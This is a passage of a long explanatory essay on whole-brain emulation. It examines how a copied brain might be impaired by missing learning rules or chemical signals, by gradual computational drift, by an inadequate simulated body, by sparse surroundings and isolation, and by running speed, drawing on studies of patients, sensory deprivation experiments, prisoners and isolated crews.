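An emulation without rules for changing its synapses would resemble the patient H.M. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of his brain, including part of the hippocampus, to treat his seizures (Medical Xpress, *Study sheds light on molecular underpinnings of long-term memory*, 2020). The surgery stopped the seizures, but he could no longer form new long-term memories. His language and short-term memory remained normal. An emulation with the same deficit could talk about its childhood and follow an argument, but it would later forget the conversation.

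An emulation with no learning rule anywhere would be worse off than H.M. in one respect, because synapses in the rest of his brain could still change. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before. The emulation could not learn even this kind of skill.

Experiments with drugs that block protein synthesis give some reason to expect that old memories would survive. *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, reports that a temporary block disrupts a memory if it comes during training or soon after, but that one study found no effect on recall when the block came six or more days after training. The brain seems to need at least some of this machinery to form a memory but not to recall it. The parallel is imperfect because the drug wears off, while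 the emulation's deficit would be permanent.

A wrong learning rule could do more harm than a missing one, because it could erase original memories that an emulation with frozen synapses would keep. In the simplest rules, two cells that fire together strengthen the connection between them, which makes them more likely to fire together again. Unless something restrains this feedback, it can drive connections to their maximum strength and overwrite what they stored before.

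Even a correct learning rule can fail if the computer rounds its results too coarsely. Linssen and Koene note that some models save computer memory by storing values with eight bits or fewer. Eight bits can represent only 256 different synapse strengths. If one piano lesson should change a synapse by less than half the gap between two neighbouring values, ordinary rounding cancels the change, and even a thousand such lessons would leave the synapse as it was. Such an emulation might learn from a single dramatic event but not from practice.

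### Missing chemical signals

Neurons also release substances, such as dopamine, noradrenaline and orexin, that change the way many other cells respond. An early emulation built from electron microscope images could easily leave out much of this chemistry, which would probably disturb its mood, sleep and attention.

Small differences in brain chemistry have measurable effects on thinking. The enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps with planning and holding things in mind. Linssen and Koene cite research that links a common variant of the COMT gene to better working memory. They also note that hundreds of genetic variants each make a tiny difference to intelligence, and suspect that many slight omissions in a model could add up similarly. This is plausible, but studies of genetic differences between healthy people can't show what would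 happen if dopamine were missing altogether.

Diseases that deplete the brain's chemical signals suggest how an emulation might be impaired without them. In the most common form of narcolepsy with sudden muscle weakness, patients have lost most of the cells that make orexin, and they fall asleep repeatedly during the day. Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine. Patients move more slowly, and many also become depressed or apathetic. An emulation without these signals might be unable to stay awake, or might be awake but have no interest in anything.

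These patients lose mainly one or a few chemical systems, usually over years, while the rest of the brain adapts. An emulation could lack dozens from the start. Its makers could add a steady level of simulated dopamine, much as doctors give drugs for Parkinson's disease, but this would not restore the moment-to-moment changes that help guide attention and learning. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that cheap emulations would have mental disorders not found in nature, in which case medical textbooks would be of limited help.

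Symptoms could also mislead anyone looking for their cause. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that losing sleep after learning disrupts the reactivation of engram cells, so recall fails even though the engram's structure stays intact. An emulation that could not sleep properly might therefore appear to have a faulty learning rule. Low mood would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from an error in the copy or from the lack of a body.

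### Errors that grow while the emulation runs

A computer calculates a brain's activity in small time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments fire together. Linssen and Koene report that this false synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, but halving their length roughly doubles the computation. This fault would be present from the start, and engineers could find it by rerunning the emulation with shorter steps.

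Errors that build up slowly are harder to catch. *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* describes a simulated network that stored a memory in the connections between cells that had fired together. Those connections gradually decayed, and the network lost the memory unless another mechanism compensated. Living brains constantly replace their molecules, so they must have ways of preserving the information they store. An emulation that modelled the decay but not the repair would slowly lose its memories.

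Such a fault could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a programming error makes the inhibitory connections in the population with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 lose 0.1% of their strength each day. After one day, the population's activity is 2.006 times its input instead of 2, which nobody would notice. It reaches 2.8 times after 100 days and 9 times after 300. After about 405 days, the activity no longer settles at a steady level and keeps growing.

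Dementia is the nearest clinical parallel, because its damage accumulates for years before diagnosis. Unlike doctors, operators could restart an emulation from the original scan with the error fixed, but it would remember nothing of its life since the first start. Operators would also need to distinguish drift from the harmless divergence that Sandberg and Bostrom expect even of a good emulation.

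### How much damage a memory can survive

Memories can probably withstand a fair amount of error. In a living brain, synapses form and disappear, and the group of cells that represents a memory can shift within days. *Memory on ice* reports that Columbian ground squirrels still knew their way through a maze after nine months of hibernation, a state in which neurons undergo substantial remodelling. On their first attempt afterwards, the trained squirrels did 41–98% better than newcomers on measures such as time taken and wrong turns.

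In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato, Tsutsumi and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026), researchers trained mice to associate a particular setting with a mild shock, or to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then switched on a set of neurons that puts mice into a state like hibernation, and kept them in it for two days. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared within 24 hours. Neurons there also fired about 70% less. After hibernation, the mice remembered the shock and found the food as well as mice that had not hibernated.

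Synapses were more likely to survive where one sending terminal contacted several spines, the small bumps on receiving cells, or where spines belonging to the same memory sat close together. The size of a synapse's spine did not determine whether the synapse survived. Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the work, concludes that only particular clusters matter for long-term memory and that the rest may be dispensable.

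The study shows that the hippocampus can lose synapses for a time and recover with the memory intact. The mice took the memory tests after hibernation, and many of the lost spines reappeared in the same places after recovery, according to a passage from the paper quoted by GEN, a biotechnology news site. The study therefore doesn't show that a mouse can remember while half its synapses are missing. An emulation could not repeat the regrowth unless its makers knew the rule that guides new spines to the old places.

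The study also does not show that a memory can survive the loss of any half of its synapses. The researchers kept a second group of mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. Live Science reports that these mice also lost many synapses, including the kind of clusters that survived in the hibernating mice, and that they did forget. Scanning errors would not tend to spare the important clusters, so in this respect the anaesthetised mice may be the better guide to the effects of a bad scan. But the drug and the anaesthetic could have harmed memory in other ways. Yu-Ju Lin, the first author, told GEN that the team had "not yet proven a causal link" between the clusters and memory retention.

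The experiment also tested only simple memories of a place, in the hippocampus, over a few days. It cannot show how similar damage would affect a forty-year-old memory, a skill or a temperament. But losing a random 1% of synapses is a much smaller injury than the one these mice recovered from, and the result makes it less likely that every missed synapse impairs the emulation.

In the Korean experiments, the size of synapses did affect recall, which complicates Tanaka's conclusion. The two findings may be compatible, because Tanaka's team studied which synapses last and Kang's studied which changes let a cue bring a memory back. Tanaka also says that his results don't contradict the usual view that stronger synapses are needed to form a memory. An emulation with the right pattern of connections but poor estimates of their strength might therefore contain its memories but be unable to recall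 them.

### Testing the copy

Before anyone relied on an emulation, its makers would want to measure its fidelity, or how closely its activity and behaviour match those of the original brain. Linssen and Koene, who work at Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, propose standardised tests of fidelity in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*.

They suggest testing the network and the person separately. The network tests would measure how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, how closely cells fire together, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. These measurements could expose runaway activity or false synchrony before the emulation says anything. The tests could also compare versions of the emulation that use different time steps or numbers of bits. If a finer version behaves differently from a coarser one, the coarser one is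 probably inadequate.

To assess the person, testers would borrow from existing psychological tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, and the subject has to notice and adapt. In the Stroop test, the subject names the ink colour of a printed word, which may be the name of a different colour. Other tests cover movement, language and social understanding. Testers would add questions about private memories and the person's line of work.

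Tests should check whether the emulation matches the original. If the original was dyslexic, the emulation should be too, and an improvement would count as an error. The original has to take the same tests before the scan, because they can't be tested after a destructive one. This works for psychological tests but works badly for network tests, because nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living human brain. For the other neurons, testers would have to compare the emulation with typical human brains, and a copy could pass that comparison and still have lost much of what made the person an individual.

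Linssen and Koene also note that researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or on what scores would be good enough, and cannot yet tell what a pattern of spikes means. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

They also suggest giving the first tests directly after uploading, because a person's goals and personality may shift once they have left their body behind. Early testing is sensible for detecting immediate damage, but it would miss many other problems. So would a short conversation, which H.M. could hold perfectly well. In the N-back task, one of the memory tests they describe, people judge whether each item in a sequence matches the one shown a few steps earlier. This requires holding things in mind for seconds, which H.M. could still do, so an emulation with no lasting memory might pass.

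To find that deficit, a tester could teach the emulation something, leave, and ask about it the next day, after it had slept. Faulty learning from practice might take weeks of lessons to show. An emulation with the drifting inhibition described above would pass almost any test on the first day and have a crisis in the second year. Testers would need to repeat the whole set of tests for months or years and compare each result with the last. If they found a fault late, they might have to discard a version that had been living all that time, which is an ethical problem as well as an expense.

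## What an incomplete body would do to the mind

Even a perfect copy of a brain could feel unwell when it started running. The original spent decades exchanging signals with a body, which the laboratory would have to replace with a program or a robot.

Receptors in the skin detect touch, heat and pain. Receptors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch, which gives people their position sense, the ability to tell where their hands are with their eyes shut. The inner ear detects the head's tilt and rotation, which helps with balance. People are less aware of the signals from their internal organs. The vagus nerve carries much of the information about the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem. Hormones and nutrients reach the brain in the blood and contribute to hunger, thirst and fatigue.

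If a simulated body left out a signal, the brain could respond as if something were wrong. Pressure sensors in the large arteries fire less when blood pressure falls, so a brain that received no signal from them would react as if the pressure had collapsed. Fat cells release a hormone called leptin, and the brain responds to a lack of it as it would to starvation. The few people born unable to make leptin are intensely hungry from infancy. An emulation whose simulated blood contained no leptin might be just as hungry, however much it ate. Its makers could hold leptin at a normal level, but the emulation's appetite would then not reflect how well fed its simulated body was.

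### How good the simulated body has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom call a body simulation adequate if it gives the emulation enough information, of the right kind, to function and act, and convincing if it feels nearly or exactly like the original body. They think early emulations need only an adequate body, and conclude that simulating the body is not a major bottleneck. They would want a better simulation for an emulation that runs for a long time, since people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

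Their case rests mostly on how much computing a simulated body would need. By 2008, an ordinary workstation could run a model of the human skeleton with 200 bones and over 300 possible joint movements. Simulating all of the roughly 600 muscles as soft tissue would take about a hundred trillion calculations a second, far fewer than a detailed brain model needs. The body's chemistry involves some 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, but their levels mostly change over seconds or longer. Simple models of blood oxygen exist, and might be enough to make an emulation feel the effects of running upstairs.

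Some senses are harder to simulate than others. Balance needs hardly any computation, while realistic touch may need updating thousands of times a second. Eating is hard to simulate because flavour combines taste, smell and texture, so the program may need an especially detailed model of whatever is in the mouth. Pain could be fairly simple, with the program activating pain receptors when a force or temperature is too high. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest leaving out the pain of inflammation.

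Simulating the body's chemistry would probably take little computing power, and a program can easily track the level of a hormone. But for the emulation to respond properly, its makers must also know what that hormone does to each type of neuron it reaches, and an electron microscope scan shows very little of this.

A new emulation may also have to learn to use its body. The spinal cord contains flexible circuits for standing and stepping, and some of its neurons learn. If technicians scan only the brain, they lose any control of movement stored in the original's cord. They could attach a generic spinal cord and let it and the brain adapt to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this might take months of the emulation's time, like rehabilitation after an injury, and that the simulated body would be essentially paralysed in the meantime. An emulation that couldn't change its synapses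 might never learn to use a generic cord. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid much of the problem with little extra work, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

In *Presence after death* (2019), Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, imagines life in a merely adequate body. A clinic's scan works perfectly, and the copy wakes up in a standard virtual body with its own face and voice. It orders a latte, which tastes wrong and doesn't seem to reach its stomach, because it has no stomach. Its fingertips are smooth, because leaving out fingerprints saves computer memory. It can hold its breath without getting dizzy, because its world contains no oxygen. The copy is delighted anyway and thinks the procedure was worth the money.

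Graziano had asked for more in an earlier essay. He stressed how tightly the brain is coupled to the body's nerves and glands, and said that a successful simulation would have to deal with this complexity, according to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *The challenges of copying a mind* (2016). The two essays are compatible if the virtual body does a lot that the copy never notices. The copy has no lungs or blood, but its brainstem must be receiving plausible readings of blood gases and blood pressure, or it would have more serious complaints.

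### The argument from embodied cognition

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that a mind could survive such a change of body. They draw on embodied cognition, the view that thought and emotion depend on the body as well as the brain.

The strong form of the argument is that there can be no mind without a living body. *Brain in a vat or body in a world* (2012) describes one version, the "enactive" view, in which consciousness is a process by which a living body regulates itself. On the opposing "brainbound" view, the body affects experience only by affecting the brain. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks consciousness is far more than an algorithm. According to Undark's review of his book *Feeling & Knowing*, he compares uploading to reading a recipe instead of eating the meal.

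Defenders of the enactive view argue that the vat in the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment would have to be a substitute body. To keep the brain working normally, it would have to regulate the brain's chemistry and answer each of its outputs with a suitable input. This is a good objection to running a brain model with nothing attached, but Sandberg and Bostrom's design includes a body simulator, which might be such a substitute. To rule out the simulator, the strong form of the enactive view must add that a substitute body has to be alive. No study of patients can test this claim, because every patient has a living body.

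The weak form of the claim is that a mind in a reduced body would be different or poorer. An article in The Conversation gives the example of picking up a small object. Soft, sensitive fingertips make this easier because the brain doesn't have to calculate the grip exactly. The same task is harder with a thimble on each finger. The article concludes that a simplified robot body would change the mind, because people think through what they can perceive and do.

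Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception, goes further in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025). He thinks even minor distortions in the simulated senses could have serious mental consequences, and notes that people who have trouble sensing thirst, hunger or pain often have mental health problems. But this doesn't show that the faulty sensing caused the problems. People also seem to tolerate some distortions well. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which people accepted changes of up to 20% in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and 3% when they were.

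SelfAwarePatterns' *The implications of embodied cognition* (2019) suggests a position between the two forms, in which a human mind may need a body to develop but is resilient once formed. An emulation of an adult would already have the results of that development in its wiring. People who lose some bodily sensation as adults are the best available test of this idea, and of the weak form in general.

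### People who have lost sensation

In 1971, a 19-year-old butcher named Ian Waterman fell ill and permanently lost touch and position sense below the neck. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control them well enough to sit up. He taught himself to move by watching his limbs and planning each action, so he fell over if the lights went out. It took him more than a year to walk again. Yet he kept his memory and intelligence, and went on to hold a job. His case suggests that an emulation without these senses would find its body very hard to use but could still think. However, only a few people are known to have lost so much sensation, and Waterman could still feel pain, temperature and fatigue.

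Emotion might depend more on the body. In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes, such as a pounding heart. If he was right, a spinal cord injury should weaken emotions, because it cuts off much of the feeling from below the injury. In 1966 George Hohmann, who was paraplegic, published interviews with 25 men with such injuries. They tended to report less fear and anger than before, especially if the injury was high on the cord, although many had become more sentimental. But the men were comparing their feelings with memories, and Hohmann had no comparison group. Bob Bermond and colleagues questioned 37 patients in 1991, and most said their emotions were as strong as before or stronger. This is evidence against a general flattening of emotion, although these reports also relied on memory.

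Losing a limb doesn't remove it from the brain's picture of the body. Most amputees still feel the missing limb, and many feel pain in it. In 1997 Ronald Melzack and colleagues reported on 125 people who were born without a limb or had lost one before age six. About a fifth of those born without a limb and half of those who had lost one had felt a phantom limb. The brain therefore seems to expect a certain kind of body, partly independently of experience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* (2017) draws a similar lesson from apotemnophilia, a condition in which people want a healthy limb amputated because it doesn't feel like part of them. The post concludes that a copied mind would need a body, virtual or robotic.

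An emulation in a wheeled robot might therefore feel phantom legs, which might hurt. A virtual body could probably avoid this, since its makers could give it legs that sent the expected signals.

### People who can hardly move

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. In the classic form, patients are conscious and can think, but can only blink and move their eyes up and down. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that most patients had reasonable well-being by the standards of the questionnaires used. Carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' well-being lower than the patients did.

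In the best-known of these studies, a 2011 French survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, patients rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period they had known, to +5, as good as the best. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 72% of the 65 patients were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia.

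Bruno's team invited 168 members of a patients' association. Only 91 replied, and the team had to exclude 26 of those because they hadn't completed the questions on quality of life. The 72% who reported being happy were therefore 47 people, or 28% of those invited. The rest were probably not all unhappy, but depressed patients may well be less inclined to fill in a questionnaire, and patients who can't even move their eyes have no ordinary way to do so. The sample also included many people who had partly recovered. According to Yoshiki and colleagues, 36% could speak in sentences.

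A second French study, *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015), surveyed 67 people in 2007 and 39 of them again in 2013. Nearly three-quarters of the 39 reported a stable or better quality of life, and their level of disability in 2007 did not predict how they felt six years later. This fits the idea that people adapt, but the 28 missing from the second survey may have done worse.

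People can also rate their lives as good and still suffer a lot. Across the studies in the review, 27% to 68% of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes how people judge their lives from how they feel from moment to moment, and notes that an injury can change the standards they judge by. The French scale measures how people judge their lives. An emulation might likewise say it was glad to exist and still spend most of its day in discomfort.

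### What these patients still have

All these patients still receive signals from the body that an emulation might lack. Locked-in patients have mostly lost control of their muscles, but many can still feel their bodies. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 participants reported pain, which affected their sleep and thinking. People with a severed spinal cord still receive signals from the heart and gut, because the vagus nerve doesn't pass through the cord. All these patients also have working glands and a blood supply that carries hormones to the brain. No patient has lost touch, position sense, signals from the organs and chemical signals from the blood all at once, because nobody could survive it.

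An early emulation could easily have the opposite problem to a locked-in patient. It might talk fluently and move a virtual hand but receive almost nothing from inside its body. Being able to talk would be an advantage, since Yoshiki and colleagues found that recovering speech and using communication aids improved patients' lives. But the happy answers in the French surveys can't show that a person would be content without internal signals.

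Hormone diseases may be a better guide to how missing body chemistry would affect an emulation. People whose thyroid gland fails often become slow, tired and depressed, and a steady daily dose of the missing hormone usually helps a great deal. This suggests that even a crude simulation with constant hormone levels could prevent some serious symptoms, though not all of them. People whose adrenal glands have failed must take extra cortisol when they are ill, because their usual dose is too low for a body under stress. An emulation with fixed cortisol might likewise feel well on a quiet day but cope badly with a crisis. Simulating the blood accurately therefore seems more important for an early emulation's well-being than simulating its fingerprints.

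Unlike a doctor, the laboratory could also start the same brain model twice, once with a crude body and once with a better one, and compare the two copies. If only the copy in the crude body was listless, the body would be the likely cause. If both were listless, the cause could be the brain model or something that both bodies lacked.

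## Poor surroundings, isolation and running speed

An emulation with a working body also needs an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same two standards to simulated worlds as to simulated bodies. An adequate world lets the emulation do enough for others to judge how well the emulation works, and a convincing world is hard for the emulation to tell from reality.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought programmers already had the tools to build an adequate environment, in the software behind 3D games and in online worlds such as Second Life. These covered only sight and sound, but that might be enough for testing. They accept that a human emulation might adapt to living in such a world, but think it would probably find it confining or short of stimulation. They therefore suggest that a convincing environment may be necessary only where the emulation's long-term mental well-being is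 at stake. It would be at stake for a volunteer who hoped to live on as an emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite no study of confinement or boredom to support this. The best evidence comes from people who have lived in monotonous or lonely places, and it suggests that company may matter more than realistic scenery.

### What each sense would need

A simulated world needs a physics engine, which calculates how objects move and collide, and other programs that turn the results into input for each sense. The physics only has to be plausible. A simulated river must look and sound like a river, but nobody will check how each drop of water moves.

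Vision probably needs the most computing. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 518 to 1,037 teraFLOPS for convincing images at 30 frames a second (one teraFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second). They think the estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the program draws the whole image in full detail. An emulation needs only the detail that its simulated retinas would pick up, which is fine in the centre and coarse towards the edges.

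To simulate sound, a program can calculate how the air vibrates throughout a room. This takes up to 16 teraFLOPS for a room measuring two metres in each direction, and the requirement rises in proportion to the room's volume. A 50-cubic-metre living room would therefore need up to 100 teraFLOPS, and a 20,000-cubic-metre concert hall up to 40,000. Programmers can avoid most of this computation by tracing the paths of sounds, as they do with light. Objects must also make a noise when they collide. A basic method of simulating these noises uses about half a teraFLOPS for every thousand points on a vibrating surface, and programmers can reduce this a lot by leaving out details that people can't hear.

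Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred teraFLOPS. In 2008 that was a large share of the 1,700 teraFLOPS they attribute to Roadrunner, a record-breaking supercomputer at Los Alamos. A high-end gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 from 2025, now performs about 100 teraFLOPS. Five to ten of these cards could therefore meet even the estimate for vision that Sandberg and Bostrom consider too high.

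The brain model would need far more computing power than the simulated world. By their estimates, a spiking neural network for a human brain takes about a million teraFLOPS, and a model that includes ion channels and currents takes about ten billion. Simulating a convincing world would add less than 0.1% to the computation the spiking network needs.

Computing power is therefore a minor obstacle, but some parts of a good life would still be hard to supply. Realistic touch depends on how soft things give way and spring back, so squeezing a sponge is harder to simulate than tapping a table. Smell had received almost no attention in virtual reality by 2008, mainly because no device could deliver odours to a user. An emulation wouldn't need one, since the program could send signals straight to its olfactory nerve, but the programmers would have to know which signals to send. People have about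 350 working types of smell receptor, and biologists still don't know which molecules activate most of them.

A physics engine can't supply other people either, or give the emulation much freedom of action. In a game, the player can do only what the designers prepared for, and many of the doors don't open. A tester might not notice these limits in an hour, but an emulation living there would soon find them. The operators would also decide what the emulation could read and whom it could call. Talking to its family would take hardly any computing, but it would depend on the family's time and the laboratory's permission.

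### Volunteers in monotonous rooms

In 1951 the psychologist Donald Hebb obtained a Canadian defence grant to study the effects of monotonous surroundings, as Scientific American reported. Zubek's (1972) review of the field, *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, traces the resulting experiments, at McGill University in Montreal, to worries at the time about the "brainwashing" of prisoners and about people losing concentration while watching radar screens.

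*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes one of the McGill experiments. Thirteen male students earned $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small cubicle for three to six days, though they could leave early. They wore gloves and long cardboard cuffs to limit touch, and most wore a translucent mask that let in light but no shapes. The steady hum of fans covered other sounds.

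Nine of the 13 had visual hallucinations, which began after about 31 hours on average. Some saw only streaks or patterns like wallpaper, while others saw landscapes or groups of people. They had little control over what they saw. When the experimenter asked one student to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle, upside down. After the mask came off, the room looked wrong to all 13. For many it shimmered, or objects seemed to approach and retreat as the person moved. These effects had mostly gone within 20 minutes.

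Other laboratories later failed to reproduce the distorted vision. Zubek lists failed attempts, including several at his own laboratory at the University of Manitoba, where people spent up to 14 days in similar conditions. According to Canada's History, he tested more than 500 volunteers over fifteen years. He suspected that the McGill results came from an unusual combination of procedure, personality and motivation, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

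A much larger study for the US Army cast doubt on the hallucinations too. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966), in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, asked 551 soldiers to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle. Of the 401 who agreed, they chose 176 at random for the cubicle and assigned another 176 to ordinary life nearby. The isolated men often saw things in the dark. But men from the comparison group reported visions just as frequent and vivid after only a short time in a dark room, so darkness alone seems to have been enough to cause them.

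The four days were still unpleasant, and more than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early. They became more restless each day, lost track of time and sometimes couldn't tell whether they were awake. They did worse than the comparison group on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, including listening for a signal. Afterwards, half of the isolated men said they would volunteer again, compared with seven in eight of the men who had stayed outside.

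Participants' expectations may explain some of the symptoms in these experiments. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put 20 students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours with a desk, a sandwich and some optional sums. Ten first met an experimenter in a white coat, signed a forbidding release form and saw a tray labelled "Emergency Tray". Their room had a red alarm button. The other ten were told they were a comparison group. The first ten did worse on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences passed a lenient statistical test. They also reported more symptoms, such as wavering walls, and one pressed the button.

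Orne and Scheibe point out that this result doesn't mean deprivation itself has no effect. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared a secluded office with a room that shut out light and sound. The 36 participants reported slightly more distorted perceptions than usual in the office, and more again in the dark, silent room. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel and Mason, 2015), a second study of 46 people, found that a general tendency to hallucinate was the best predictor of who would be affected, while suggestibility did not predict it. Even so, the participants knew they were in a deprivation experiment, and cues such as an alarm button can influence people who aren't unusually suggestible.

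These studies are fairly reassuring about crude scenery for an emulation. Even a game from 2008 has shapes, colours and changing sounds, which the volunteers lacked, so an emulation in such a world should be less likely to hallucinate than they were. It might well become bored and restless, and if a technician had warned it that it might go mad, it would have reason to expect the worst.

A fault in the simulated eyes would be more worrying. If it turned every scene into a bright fog, the emulation would be much like a student in the McGill mask. Doane had four more people wear only the mask, and encouraged them to walk about, talk and listen to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, one for the first time while out for a walk, so company and movement were evidently not enough to prevent it. Darkness seemed to help. When Doane put five persistent hallucinators in the dark, their visions became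 more vivid for a few minutes, then faded or stopped. The sample is very small, but it suggests that operators who couldn't fix the fog should try replacing it with darkness.

### Prisoners and isolated crews

The review *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* places isolation, solitary confinement and sensory deprivation on one spectrum of decreasing physical and social stimulation. An emulation alone in a plain virtual flat would be closer to a prisoner in solitary confinement than to a masked student in a sensory deprivation experiment, because it could see and hear well but would have little company and little control over its day.

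Solitary confinement usually means spending at least 22 hours a day alone in a cell. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts, many of whom had become oversensitive to noise, panicked or hallucinated. But the men were suing the prison over their conditions, so they had a reason to emphasize the harm. In 2014 Fatos Kaba and colleagues reported on nearly 245,000 stays in New York City's jails. About 7% of the stays included solitary confinement, but these accounted for more than half of all acts of self-harm.

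Researchers disagree about how much of this harm isolation causes. People put in solitary confinement are more likely to have been violent or mentally ill already. Kaba's team adjusted for serious mental illness, age, ethnicity and length of stay, and still found that prisoners punished with solitary were about seven times as likely as other prisoners to harm themselves. However, some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of solitary. Isolation caused those injuries, but they aren't evidence that it made the prisoners mentally ill.

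A 2010 study of about 250 Colorado prisoners followed isolated men for a year and found that most did not deteriorate. Like the comparison groups, they improved slightly at first and then stayed much the same. Critics replied that many of the isolated men had spent time in punishment cells before the first test, and that some of the comparison group spent time in isolation too. Both flaws would tend to hide any harm. Researchers can't randomly assign prisoners to years of solitary, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The danger to people who are already vulnerable is better established, and a first emulation with errors in its brain model might well be one of them.

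Members of a small crew have company, but they can't choose it or get away from it. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, until November 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that one man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, while two others showed no sign of trouble. The two most stressed and exhausted men accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts. Six people are too few to estimate how common each reaction would be, but the study shows that people can respond very differently to the same surroundings.

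In another study, published in 2019, Alexander Stahn and colleagues scanned the brains of nine people before and after 14 months at a German research station in Antarctica. The crew lost about 7% of the volume of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, compared with people who had stayed at home. The researchers suspected that monotony and isolation had caused the loss, but the crew had also lived through a polar winter, which could have affected their brains in other ways.

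Crews like these have advantages that an emulation might lack, including screening, useful work and a date for going home. A laboratory could choose a volunteer who had already coped well with a polar winter or a long space mission, and it could promise useful work. A date for going home is harder to offer, because after destructive scanning there is no biological life to go back to.

Some isolated people also come to feel that they or the world around them are unreal. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, finds reports of this from prisons, polar expeditions and long hospital stays. It suggests the cause may be a mismatch between the sensations the brain expects and those it receives. An emulation could have such mismatches all day, for example if its coffee had no smell or its body sent the wrong signals. A therapist could not tell it that the feeling was mistaken, because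 its surroundings would be simulated.

### When the emulation runs too slowly or too fast

Running speed can isolate an emulation even if its surroundings are excellent. An emulation running at one hundredth of normal speed wouldn't feel slow, provided its simulated world slowed down with it. Sandberg and Bostrom note that simulating the world at this speed takes less computing power, because the program has a hundred times as long to draw each scene. But a conversation that felt ten minutes long to the emulation would take nearly 17 hours in the outside world.

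Software could make the conversation bearable by speeding up the emulation's words for the person outside and slowing down that person's reply for the emulation. A ten-second question from the emulation would take about 17 minutes of outside time, so the person outside could do something else while waiting. The emulation would notice no delay as long as somebody was ready to answer, so the laboratory would need people on call day and night.

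The emulation's family would still seem to age alarmingly fast. A friend's weekend visit would last less than half an hour of the emulation's time. Over two months of its life, more than 16 years would pass outside. If it met its newborn grandchild one evening, the child would be walking and talking by the end of its next week.

A slow emulation couldn't escape from its simulated world by using a robot, either. A cup falling off a real table would seem to the emulation to hit the floor in four thousandths of a second. The emulation would have to run at close to normal speed to act in the physical world with anything like human skill.

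Running too fast causes the opposite problem. At a thousand times normal speed, the emulation would wait nearly three hours for a ten-second answer, and almost a year while a friend got eight hours' sleep. It could exchange letters with people outside but could hardly have a conversation. This problem is easier to avoid, because operators can slow the emulation down whenever someone wants to talk to it, whereas speeding up a slow one requires a better computer or a simpler model.

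Sandberg and Bostrom expect even early emulations to run close to real time. They found that most brain simulations of their day ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than living tissue, though a few came close to real time. They attribute these speeds mainly to scientists choosing models that fitted their computers and simulating only as many seconds as they needed, which gave them little reason to insist on speed. On this view, a shortage of computing power would limit how long an early emulation ran rather than how fast.

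This argument isn't very convincing for a human emulation. The scientists could make their models smaller when the computer was too slow, but a laboratory copying a whole person can't leave out most of the neurons. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich used a cluster of 27 processors to simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, and one second of activity took 50 days to compute. Elsewhere in their report, Sandberg and Bostrom describe real-time performance as a more serious problem than storing the model.

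An emulation's running speed depends heavily on its level of detail. El Capitan, which led the world ranking of supercomputers in 2025, performs about 1.8 million teraFLOPS. By the 2008 estimates, that is enough to run a human brain as a spiking network in real time. If the emulation also needed ion channels and currents, El Capitan would be more than 5,000 times too slow, and one minute of experience would take nearly four days. These estimates are very rough, and they assume the computer works at full efficiency, which it wouldn't. AI data centres can do many more calculations per second, but mostly at low precision, which could introduce rounding errors of the kind Linssen and Koene describe.

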